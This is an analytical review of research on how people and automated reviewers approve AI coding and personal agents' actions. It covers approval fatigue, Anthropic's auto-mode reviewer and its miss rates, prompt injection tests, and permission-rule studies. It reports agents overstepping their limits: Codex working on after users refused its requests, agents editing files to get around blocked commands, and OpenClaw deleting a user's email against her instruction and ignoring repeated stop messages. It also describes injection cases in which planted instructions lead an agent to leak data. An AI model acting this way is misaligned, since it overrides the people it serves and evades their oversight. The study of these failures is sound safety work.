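When a user refuses a request, the agent usually tries to finish the task another way. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had refused several of Codex's requests. Codex then stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that users should be able to rule out a whole approach, such as anything that requires their password, as well as a single action, such as reading the password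 file.

How often the harness pauses for approval depends on its settings. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's manual mode requires approval for most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Its "bypass permissions" mode skips nearly all checks and is meant only for isolated machines.

### What Claude Code users approve

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Five months earlier, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 percent. The rise could reflect less attention from users, better agents or a different way of counting.

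Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly equivalent because a Python program can also delete files or send data. It's unclear whether the 5 and 43 percent figures refer to all users or only to those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed altogether.

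Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high approval rate suggests many people are clicking by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence for that, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything when dangerous requests are rare. Someone who refuses 3 percent of requests at random has the same approval rate as someone who carefully refuses the worst 3 percent. Users may also refuse a command for reasons unrelated to safety, such as thinking it is a waste of time.

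Anthropic also points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, which shows that they push back when they have something to judge. The rejection rate for commands could still be far lower, even if users read them properly, because there are many reasons to dislike a plan and very few to dislike a request to list the files in a folder.

Still, reviewing a plan is probably a better use of a person's attention, because a plan explains the purpose of the work and one decision can replace dozens. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information. Most prompts in real products instead show a raw command on a single line, and some show only a request to allow "this action".

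Users approve a plan before the agent has discovered what the task involves, which is a weakness of plans. A plan such as "Run the tests and fix any failures" could lead to almost any command. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they requested, 59 percent wanted it to check with them when it departed from the original plan, compared with 34 percent of the others. Approving a plan therefore works best if something can detect when the agent departs from it.

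### One dangerous command each

The best way to test whether people read prompts is to plant a dangerous one. Anthropic reported such an experiment in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were joining a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the experiment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

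The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The announcement gives the number of commands on which only one of them was right, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

These testers seldom caught what the automated reviewer missed. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, about 5 percent, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked. Stopping every command that either the reviewer or a tester objected to would have raised detection only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

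People also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17 percent of those that came early but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Habituation is a likely cause, since students in the app-store experiment also refused fewer risky apps with each additional warning. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group or whether the command's timing was random.

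The testers also had little to lose, since they weren't protecting their own code and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. People ignored far more browser warnings in laboratory studies than in everyday browsing, so 13.6 percent may be too low for developers working on their own projects. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

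The choice of clearly dangerous commands probably favored the automated reviewer. Anthropic designed it to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, so it should be best at recognizing commands like these. A person's main advantage is knowing what they asked for and why, which matters more when a command is dangerous only in context.

Anthropic also does not report how often the testers or the automated reviewer wrongly blocked commands in the experiment. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic had published a low false-block rate in March, which makes excessive blocking an unlikely explanation for the result, but that rate came from an earlier version and a different set of actions.

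Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it published the results in the announcement that it was making that product the default. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which gives some protection against biased counting but not against choosing a test that favors the product. Still, bias alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 75 percentage points. The experiment is good evidence that people clicking through prompts in an unfamiliar project miss most obvious dangers, but much weaker evidence about careful developers working on systems they know well.

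### What developers say about their own reviewing

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer; 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them, and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but similar requests kept coming and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

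The same survey suggests that people check some prompts more carefully than others. About 77 percent said they took more care with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 percent said they did so when a request was unexpected. Nurses triage alarms in a similar way, and the approach is sensible if users can tell at a glance which requests are risky. However, respondents were describing their own behavior and may have overstated their care. About 70 percent said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with fewer than half saying they read the requests carefully.

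Wu and colleagues found that developers who are careful with an agent's code aren't necessarily careful with its actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67 percent did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for approving actions carelessly, because the finished code may look fine even if the agent read a password or deleted a file while writing it.

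Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The two groups probably differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much work they hand to agents, since learning about incidents is unlikely to make people careless. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that warning developers about past incidents will make them read prompts.

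None of these surveys followed people over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) came closer by using records of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. It covered 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code became 22 percent less frequent between the first and last tenths of their reviews.

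Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best fits these results, but they acknowledge having no direct measure of code quality. If the agents had improved, reviewers would approve more and find less to comment on. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period, so reviewers are unlikely to have become more lenient in general, but better agents would produce the same contrast. The rise in approval of agent code followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is some evidence against better code as the explanation. But experience grows with time, so the two are hard to separate.

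Salerno and colleagues conclude that software that learns from a user's past decisions shouldn't treat 50 approvals given out of tiredness or haste as evidence that the user wants the same kind of request approved in future. Filters for prescribing alerts have the same problem when they learn from doctors who dismiss alerts by habit.

### Prompts that show a command but not its effect

Reading every prompt carefully would still leave many dangers hidden. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents damaging or leaking files or having flaws that could let them do so. They judged that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information for a sensible decision. (Some reports involved both.)

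Short commands can be as uninformative as long, complicated ones like the script Codex displayed. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever setup.py contains. Another of the paper's examples is "cargo build", a standard command for building software. If the project depends on a malicious package, the same command could also read the user's login key and change their shell settings. The user would approve the command every time, and would nearly always be right to do so.

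People tend to publish reports when something has gone wrong, so the 290 reports can't be used to estimate how often prompts fail, and they include no cases where a user refused a dangerous action. The harm can be serious, though. It was permanent in 40 percent of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user had recovered.

YoloFS lets the agent act first and shows the user the effects afterwards. It holds the agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and takes a snapshot after each command so that the agent can inspect and undo its own mistakes. It still asks the user in advance about sensitive files, because reading a secret cannot be undone. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the changes stayed in the separate area, where the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents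 succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions.

The idea is promising because a list of deleted files is much easier to judge than a script. But the approach can't take back an email or restore a database on another company's server. The user also still has to read the list. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed said that with three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything".

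A less ambitious improvement would be for the prompt to state whether and how the action can be undone. Salerno and colleagues recommend this, along with stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for irreversible actions. Their interviewees already considered reversibility when deciding, but had to work it out for themselves.

### How the automated reviewer works

Anthropic introduced its automated reviewer, auto mode, in March 2026. According to Anthropic, actions that only read or search go ahead without review, as do those covered by the user's narrower standing rules. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can check them later through version control, which records changes to the code. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. Auto mode suspends very broad standing rules, such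 as one that allows any Python program, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise bypass the reviewer.

The review has two stages. In the first, a model makes a quick yes-or-no check that errs toward blocking. If the check flags an action, the same model reasons through the case before deciding. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. This prevents the agent's arguments, or instructions an attacker has planted in a web page, from influencing the model's decision. It also means the model lacks some useful context. If an agent tries to cancel a particular job, for example, the model may not be able to tell whether the agent looked up the job number or invented it.

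When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. If it has no interface for asking anyone, it shuts down. These rarer prompts should get more attention than routine ones because each follows clear signs of trouble. However, the user may have been doing something else for hours and, like Bainbridge's plant operators, will need time to work out what has been happening.

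### How often it makes mistakes

Anthropic published error rates for both stages when it introduced the system. It measured false blocks on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Artificial leaks missed |
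|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, of which 5 are dangerous, the first stage alone would block about 85 harmless actions and nearly all of the dangerous ones, so roughly one block in 19 would be justified. The two stages together would block about 4 harmless actions and 4 dangerous ones. About half of the blocks would be justified, which gives a person much more reason to take one seriously.

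The 17 percent is the most relevant figure for everyday use, but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 30 percent. The sample also leaves out oversteps that nobody noticed, because the cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had warned that risky actions might get through when the user's intent was ambiguous.

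In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness independently. They wrote 128 prompts that made the purpose clear but not the exact target, the extent of the change or the level of risk. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes the four tasks as cleaning up branches, canceling jobs, restarting services and removing old build files. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared the reviewer's decisions with what the user had authorized.

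Auto mode failed to stop 81 percent of the unauthorized actions, partly because its reviewer never checks edits to files inside the project, which made up 36.8 percent of all actions. When an agent couldn't find the command it expected to use, it often edited a file to get the same result. But even among the actions it checked, the reviewer missed 70.3 percent of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the authorized ones.

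Ji and colleagues note that these rates don't contradict Anthropic's, because they designed the tasks to be ambiguous. The rates therefore don't measure the share of dangerous actions that auto mode misses in normal work. The test also used the version available in April, and Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work. Still, the reviewer seems weaker at catching a small action on the wrong target than at catching large-scale destruction. According to Machine Heart, it missed 94 percent of unauthorized actions in the scenarios with the narrowest scope and 78 percent in those with the widest.

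Nobody appears to have given the same tasks to people, which would usefully complement the experiment with 1,053 testers. Users know which branches they meant, so they could do much better than the automated reviewer here if the prompt names the branches and they read it.

Anthropic also paid Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, to test the system by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12 percent of these attacks at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. It also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, which suggests that the changes were not just tailored to the known ones.

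Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. Anthropic reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. This is probably due mostly to the models. Even with permission checks bypassed, the attacks succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average, so the reviewer had almost nothing to prevent. Trajectory Labs had also optimized the attacks against an older Claude model, and an attacker who tailored them to the current system might succeed more often.

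### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety system had already flagged these sessions for review, and all came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

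This evidence comes from real work, unlike the experiment's, but it can't establish that auto mode is safer. The percentages refer to flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions its system flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the system flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 in auto mode. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions, making auto mode slightly worse. If the system had flagged the same share in both modes, auto mode would be much better.

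Users also choose the mode, and they may choose manual approval when more could go wrong. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure so that he can check each command himself. Anthropic's documentation also recommends manual mode for sensitive work. A database deletion is more likely in sessions that involve a live database, whoever approves the commands. But people tend to use auto mode for long tasks, which give an agent more opportunities to do damage. A fair comparison would assign similar tasks to the two modes at random, or at least match sessions by task and length.

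### A new default, and the replies to it

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team subscriptions (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). Users who had already chosen another default could keep it. Business customers on other plans had to opt in at first, but since version 2.1.283 auto mode has been the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default beyond programming the following week, to new sessions in most Claude apps on individual and team plans.

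Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change: auto mode is at least as safe as a typical user clicking through prompts, and it lets agents work for longer. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Anthropic also says that users of auto mode on business plans submit about 25 percent more pull requests, but this may be partly because keen users both adopt new features sooner and produce more code. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that can do more work unattended, which is a reason to test the safety claim independently.

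The safety case for auto mode is strongest for people who had turned the checks off, since a reviewer that misses 17 percent of dangerous actions is far better than none. But these people had already overridden the old default, so a new one may not reach them unless they accept the offer to switch. The new default automatically moves users who still had manual prompts, and its effect on them depends on how carefully they were reading those prompts. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

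Prompts also help developers catch mistakes that aren't dangerous. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65 percent said it had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction, while 34 percent said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A reviewer that looks for danger will allow a safe but pointless command. Developers who used prompts to keep track of the work will now have to watch the agent or wait for the result.

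Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, largely accepted Anthropic's argument. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but noted that auto mode still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. He was more worried about prompt injection and wanted independent confirmation of the results. In his example, a package's instructions tell the agent to download some files with a second package before running the tests. That command looks like ordinary preparation even if the second package secretly sends the user's data to an attacker. Willison could not see how any version of auto mode would catch this, and a person reading the prompt would have the same difficulty.

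Willison therefore preferred to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm. This isolation protects users even when both they and the automated reviewer are fooled, but it takes more work to set up. As Anthropic notes, each new capability needs its own configuration, and anything that needs access to the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

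## Non-programmers approving an agent's everyday actions

People without a technical background might supervise an agent that handles email, shopping and travel better than developers supervise one that writes code, because a request to read private messages is easier to understand at a glance than a shell command. Early experiments suggest that they do refuse more of what they should, but they still approve many actions they never requested.

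### Three ways of supervising a simulated day

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three permission designs in a study of 113 Americans who didn't work in the software industry. Each participant supervised a scripted assistant through 18 actions as it tidied an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished some travel plans. Eleven actions were part of the assigned task, such as booking a $35 airport ride. In the other seven, the assistant proposed to go beyond the task by calling the airport to confirm the flight, buying travel insurance and a lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, reading bank transactions and private messages, and posting publicly that the user was traveling.

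One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. A second group of 44 had an automated reviewer, which allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participant. The remaining 35 began by setting standing rules for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. For each category, they chose whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never act. Five actions fell outside these categories and went ahead automatically.

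| | Approving every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The first two groups let through 94.1 and 96.9 percent of the required actions, and completion was also high among people who wrote standing rules. The rule writers had less protection without clearly getting more done. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than people who were asked to approve every action, with a margin of error of about 12 points. They also blocked 14.5 points fewer than the group with automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

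Automated review saved time but, surprisingly, didn't make participants stricter. The reviewer, whose decisions Yan had generated in advance, forwarded all seven unrequested actions to the participant. These made up seven of the ten prompts in this group, compared with seven of 18 in the first group, which saw every request. The instructions also explained that the assistant would ask when it was unsure. Participants still refused no more of the unrequested actions than the first group did. Removing safe requests is an obvious remedy for approval fatigue, and it might help more in a longer session, since 18 prompts are unlikely to tire anyone.

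Standing rules saved only about 13 seconds compared with approving everything, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants using standing rules spent about 98 seconds answering prompts, which leaves roughly 31 seconds for writing the rules. They would write the rules only once, so they might save closer to 45 seconds on a second, similar day.

### Choosing "ask" and then approving

Standing rules could have given the strongest protection, because a single "never" blocks a whole category. But the 35 participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and automatic approval for 10. Sixteen participants chose "ask" for all four categories.

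An "ask" rule leaves the decision until the agent tries to act. Of the 245 unrequested actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and automatic approval let 15 through. Participants were prompted about the other 199 and approved 133 of them, or 66.8 percent. The other two groups approved about 40 and 46 percent of the unrequested actions.

The broad categories partly explain why people chose "ask". A "never" rule for spending would have stopped the airport ride as well as the lounge pass, and the few "never" rules did block 11 required actions. But both of the private-data actions were unrequested, and 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask" for that category. They couldn't know in advance which actions would come up, so "ask" was a reasonable choice. Some were reluctant to commit to a fixed rule even when they had a clear preference. Before the task, Yan asked participants about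 two examples in each category. In 22 cases a participant chose "never" for both examples or automatic approval for both, but in only 11 of those cases did they then set the matching rule.

It is harder to explain why participants then approved so much. Approval fatigue is an unlikely cause, because they saw fewer prompts than the first group, who reviewed every action. Selection explains only a little. Those who objected most strongly to an action may have chosen "never", leaving more willing people to answer the prompts. But the 39.6 percent blocking rate for unrequested actions already includes those blocked by "never" rules, and it would have been about 61 percent if participants had approved prompts at the same rate as the first group.

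Writing rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, so they took a prompt as a sign that the safeguard was working. Alternatively, someone who considers a category and decides against "never" may have already half accepted it. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Adding a group that is assigned four "ask" rules would help, because its members would see similar prompts without having written any rules.

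Some approvals may also have been sensible. In the first group, 88 percent approved the call to the airport, which many would regard as a harmless favor. The call doesn't explain the difference between the three groups, though, because without it they still approved about 32, 40 and 61 percent of the unrequested actions they saw. Other approvals are harder to defend as preferences, since participants who had written rules approved 24 of 56 prompts for unrequested actions like ones they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details.

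All three groups reported a high degree of control, with no reliable differences between them. This is understandable, since the participants with standing rules had personally approved 90 percent of the unrequested actions that went ahead. But it means a company can't use customers' sense of control to judge whether a permission system protects them.

Yan at first assigned participants to the three designs at random, but then recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone because it was smaller. Among the 94 participants from the original random assignment, the gap with the first group was slightly larger, at 25 points, so the later recruits didn't create it. However, only 16 of those 94 had written rules. The session took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or data. Over several weeks, people might tighten their rules after an unwelcome purchase or start approving prompts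 even more readily.

### Making rules more precise

Yan suggests that an interface should warn users how often an "ask" rule would interrupt them and offer narrower rules based on their past decisions. For example, someone who keeps approving messages to one person could allow those automatically while still checking messages to anyone new.

Software could also predict what the user would choose. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant should share in various situations. Their system predicted these choices with 85.1 percent accuracy overall and 94.4 percent among its high-confidence predictions. But participants often shared too much or too little, so such a system could learn their mistakes, like the filters trained on doctors' responses to prescribing alerts.

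Even a clear rule needs software that can tell which actions it covers. Yan set the categories by hand for the experiment but also built a classifier that assigned them from each tool's description. In a simulation of "never" rules, the classifier missed 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4 percent of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11 percent, but users might then approve those cases.

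### Why detection was so much lower in the coding study

The people who approved every action in Yan's experiment blocked 59.6 percent of the unrequested ones, while the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's coding study refused only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. The two studies differ in several ways that could each affect the result:

| | Simulated day | Coding study |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to refuse | 7 of 18 | One per session |
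| What the prompt contained | Plain description | Command |
| Length | 18 prompts | More than 50 prompts for some testers |
| What was wrong | Outside the task, often minor | Clearly dangerous |

Session length can't explain most of the gap, because the testers caught only about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early. Rarity probably matters more, given the low-prevalence effect in baggage screening. Yan's participants also had a hint about what to look for, because five of the eight questions they answered beforehand were about things the assistant might do without being asked, including reading private messages. The coding testers got no such hint, and they had a project to work on, while Yan's participants only had to supervise.

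Technical wording alone is also an unlikely explanation, because people can evidently catch many bad commands when they expect them. In a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players approved or refused a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 34 percent of the commands were threats, and the average player caught roughly two thirds of them. However, these players had chosen a game about spotting threats, and some did well partly by refusing almost everything. Only 21 percent caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

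Players in the game missed 12 percent of the obviously destructive commands but 35 percent of those that went beyond the agent's proper scope, such as reading a file of passwords. On that basis, the coding testers should have had the easier job, since their commands were clearly dangerous. To separate these causes, researchers would have to change one at a time, for example by repeating Yan's simulated day with a single unrequested action among 200 requests.

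### Prompts that explain the consequence

Some harmful requests look harmless even when described in plain language. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and ask for approval to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so to notice the problem, the user would need to know how the agent made the file.

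The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them malicious, and divided the volunteers equally among four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt contained | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
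| The same facts, organized around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

In the invoice example, the last version showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. The user still had to decide whether this broke the original instruction. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Whether organizing that information helped further was uncertain, because the statistical interval included the possibility of no effect. The last two versions did equally badly when the danger depended on a chain of several steps, with participants approving 7 of 30 such requests in each.

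Better prompts also take longer to read. At these speeds, someone who answers 50 prompts a day would spend about 28 minutes on the most informative version and 14 on the simplest. The extra time may be worthwhile for a payment, but few people would accept it for every calendar entry. The software also has to work out each action's consequence correctly, since a reassuring but mistaken summary could be worse than none.

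### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

An agent can also run into websites that try to manipulate their visitors, for example with a pre-ticked consent box or a confusing opt-out. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 people on 16 imitation websites, each with one such trick. Every participant completed eight tasks alone and oversaw recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web agent, doing the other eight. They could approve the agent's actions by letting the recording continue, or object by skipping it. The researchers didn't tell them what the study was about.

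On average, people avoided the 16 tricks about 85 percent of the time when overseeing the agent, compared with 72 percent when working alone. They did better with the agent on ten tricks, the same on four and worse on two. But each condition had only about 11 people per trick, so one person could change a trick's result by about nine percentage points.

Much of this was due to the agent. When the researchers tested Operator without an overseer, it avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user on the other five. The overseers did worst on those five tricks, avoiding only 54 percent of them on average. That was better than the 33 percent they avoided alone, but it suggests that an agent can stop at the right moment and still get the wrong answer from the user.

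The overseers' attention narrowed to the path the agent had chosen. Several looked only at the product it selected and overlooked manipulative claims about the others. One participant accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then went back to the website and noticed that they might be too small. Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66 percent of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59 percent of those they did alone. They often avoided a trick without recognizing it, because they objected as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions.

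The display made this worse because it put the agent's written plan beside its actions on the website. Eight participants said they often missed actions while switching between the two. Thirteen had to guess why the agent made a choice. Tang and colleagues suggest marking the agent's reasons and any suspicious features on the web page itself. But highlighting only what the agent has noticed could narrow people's attention even further, so the display should also show the options the agent rejected.

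### Confirming partway through a task

Checking every step is tedious, but if users check only the final result, one early mistake can spoil everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) looked for the best points to check in between. They first watched eight people use agents. When a result was wrong, users typically inspected each step from the beginning until they found the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers then built a model that estimates how long each of these activities takes and how likely each step is to succeed. It works backward from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimize the user's expected total time.

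Suppose a task has ten steps and each succeeds 90 percent of the time. If the user checks only at the end, the agent redoes 4.1 steps on average, counting only the first round of repairs. Adding a check after the fifth step reduces this to 2.6. If each step takes 20 seconds, the extra check saves about 30 seconds of repeated work. But if each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, the extra check saves only about 5 seconds, so a 10-second check is no longer worthwhile on time alone.

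Zhou and colleagues tested their model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Intermediate checks reduced the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5 percent, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Each check also took 38 percent less time, because people had fewer steps to consider. With intermediate checks, people took about 29 percent less time when the error happened early, about 2 percent less when it happened in the middle, and 4.5 percent more when it happened late.

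These results provide little evidence about how well people catch dangerous actions. Six of each participant's seven tasks contained an error, so people had every reason to look for one, and the study measured time and preference, not how many harmful actions they stopped. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that high-stakes actions may need a mandatory check however reliable the agent is. That check would have to come before the action, even if a later one would be more efficient. A user can correct a shopping cart at any point before paying, but a check after the agent has sent the money comes too late.

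## Stopping a running agent, and what happens when nobody answers

When a check comes too late or never appears, the user's remaining protection is to stop the agent while it is running. In February 2026, a safety researcher at Meta tried to do this from her phone but was unable to.

### An agent that kept deleting email

Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. She then told it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting messages anyway.

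*11 posts tagged “openclaw”* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue finally ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent and killed all the processes there, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

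By then the agent had deleted hundreds of emails. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the academic Kate Crawford told an industry conference the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox. That is probably an exaggeration, because a command in the screenshot spared recent messages and those on a list to keep. The command also referred to moving messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so Yue could probably have recovered many of them.

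Yue blamed compaction, in which the software replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary when it becomes too long for the model to process at once. She concluded that this had removed her instruction. This is plausible, but it is her own diagnosis. She also thought she might have missed an instruction to "be proactive" when she deleted them from the agent's files. And losing her original instruction doesn't explain why the agent carried on after three new messages telling it not to.

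The agent later apologized and saved a rule to its memory that it must show a plan and get approval before acting. A saved rule may survive compaction better than a chat message, but the model still has to read and follow it.

### Asking the model to stop, and stopping it from outside

While an agent is working, the surrounding software passes the user's messages to the model only between commands. If the current command is a loop that deletes a thousand emails, even a model that always obeys can't react until the loop has finished. The model then has to act on the message despite everything else in the conversation that points toward continuing.

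A stop enforced outside the model doesn't need the model's cooperation. The software running the agent can end the current command and stop calling the model, the operating system can kill that software, or the email provider can cancel the agent's access. Yue stopped the agent by killing the processes on her computer.

Users could already halt OpenClaw by message, but only with certain phrases. According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), the 24 February release, a day after Yue's post, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list and made the software ignore punctuation at the end of a phrase. The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, also includes "stop don't do anything", so any of Yue's three commands should now work.

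The stop phrase has to be the whole message. This prevents a remark about a bus stop from ending a task, but "stop deleting my emails" doesn't trigger the halt. "Wait" and "cancel" don't trigger it either. By default, the software passes such messages to the model as guidance for its next step. Someone watching their email disappear shouldn't have to remember the right wording, so a button would be better.

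Limits that a user sets in advance have the same weakness. Yan cites the inbox incident as evidence that an instruction in ordinary language may not be enforced. In Claude Code, the automated reviewer will block a push if the user has said "don't push", but it finds that instruction by rereading the conversation. Anthropic's *Permission modes* warns that compaction can remove the instruction, and recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee. Yue's agent needed only to make suggestions, so letting it read email but not delete it would have been safer still.

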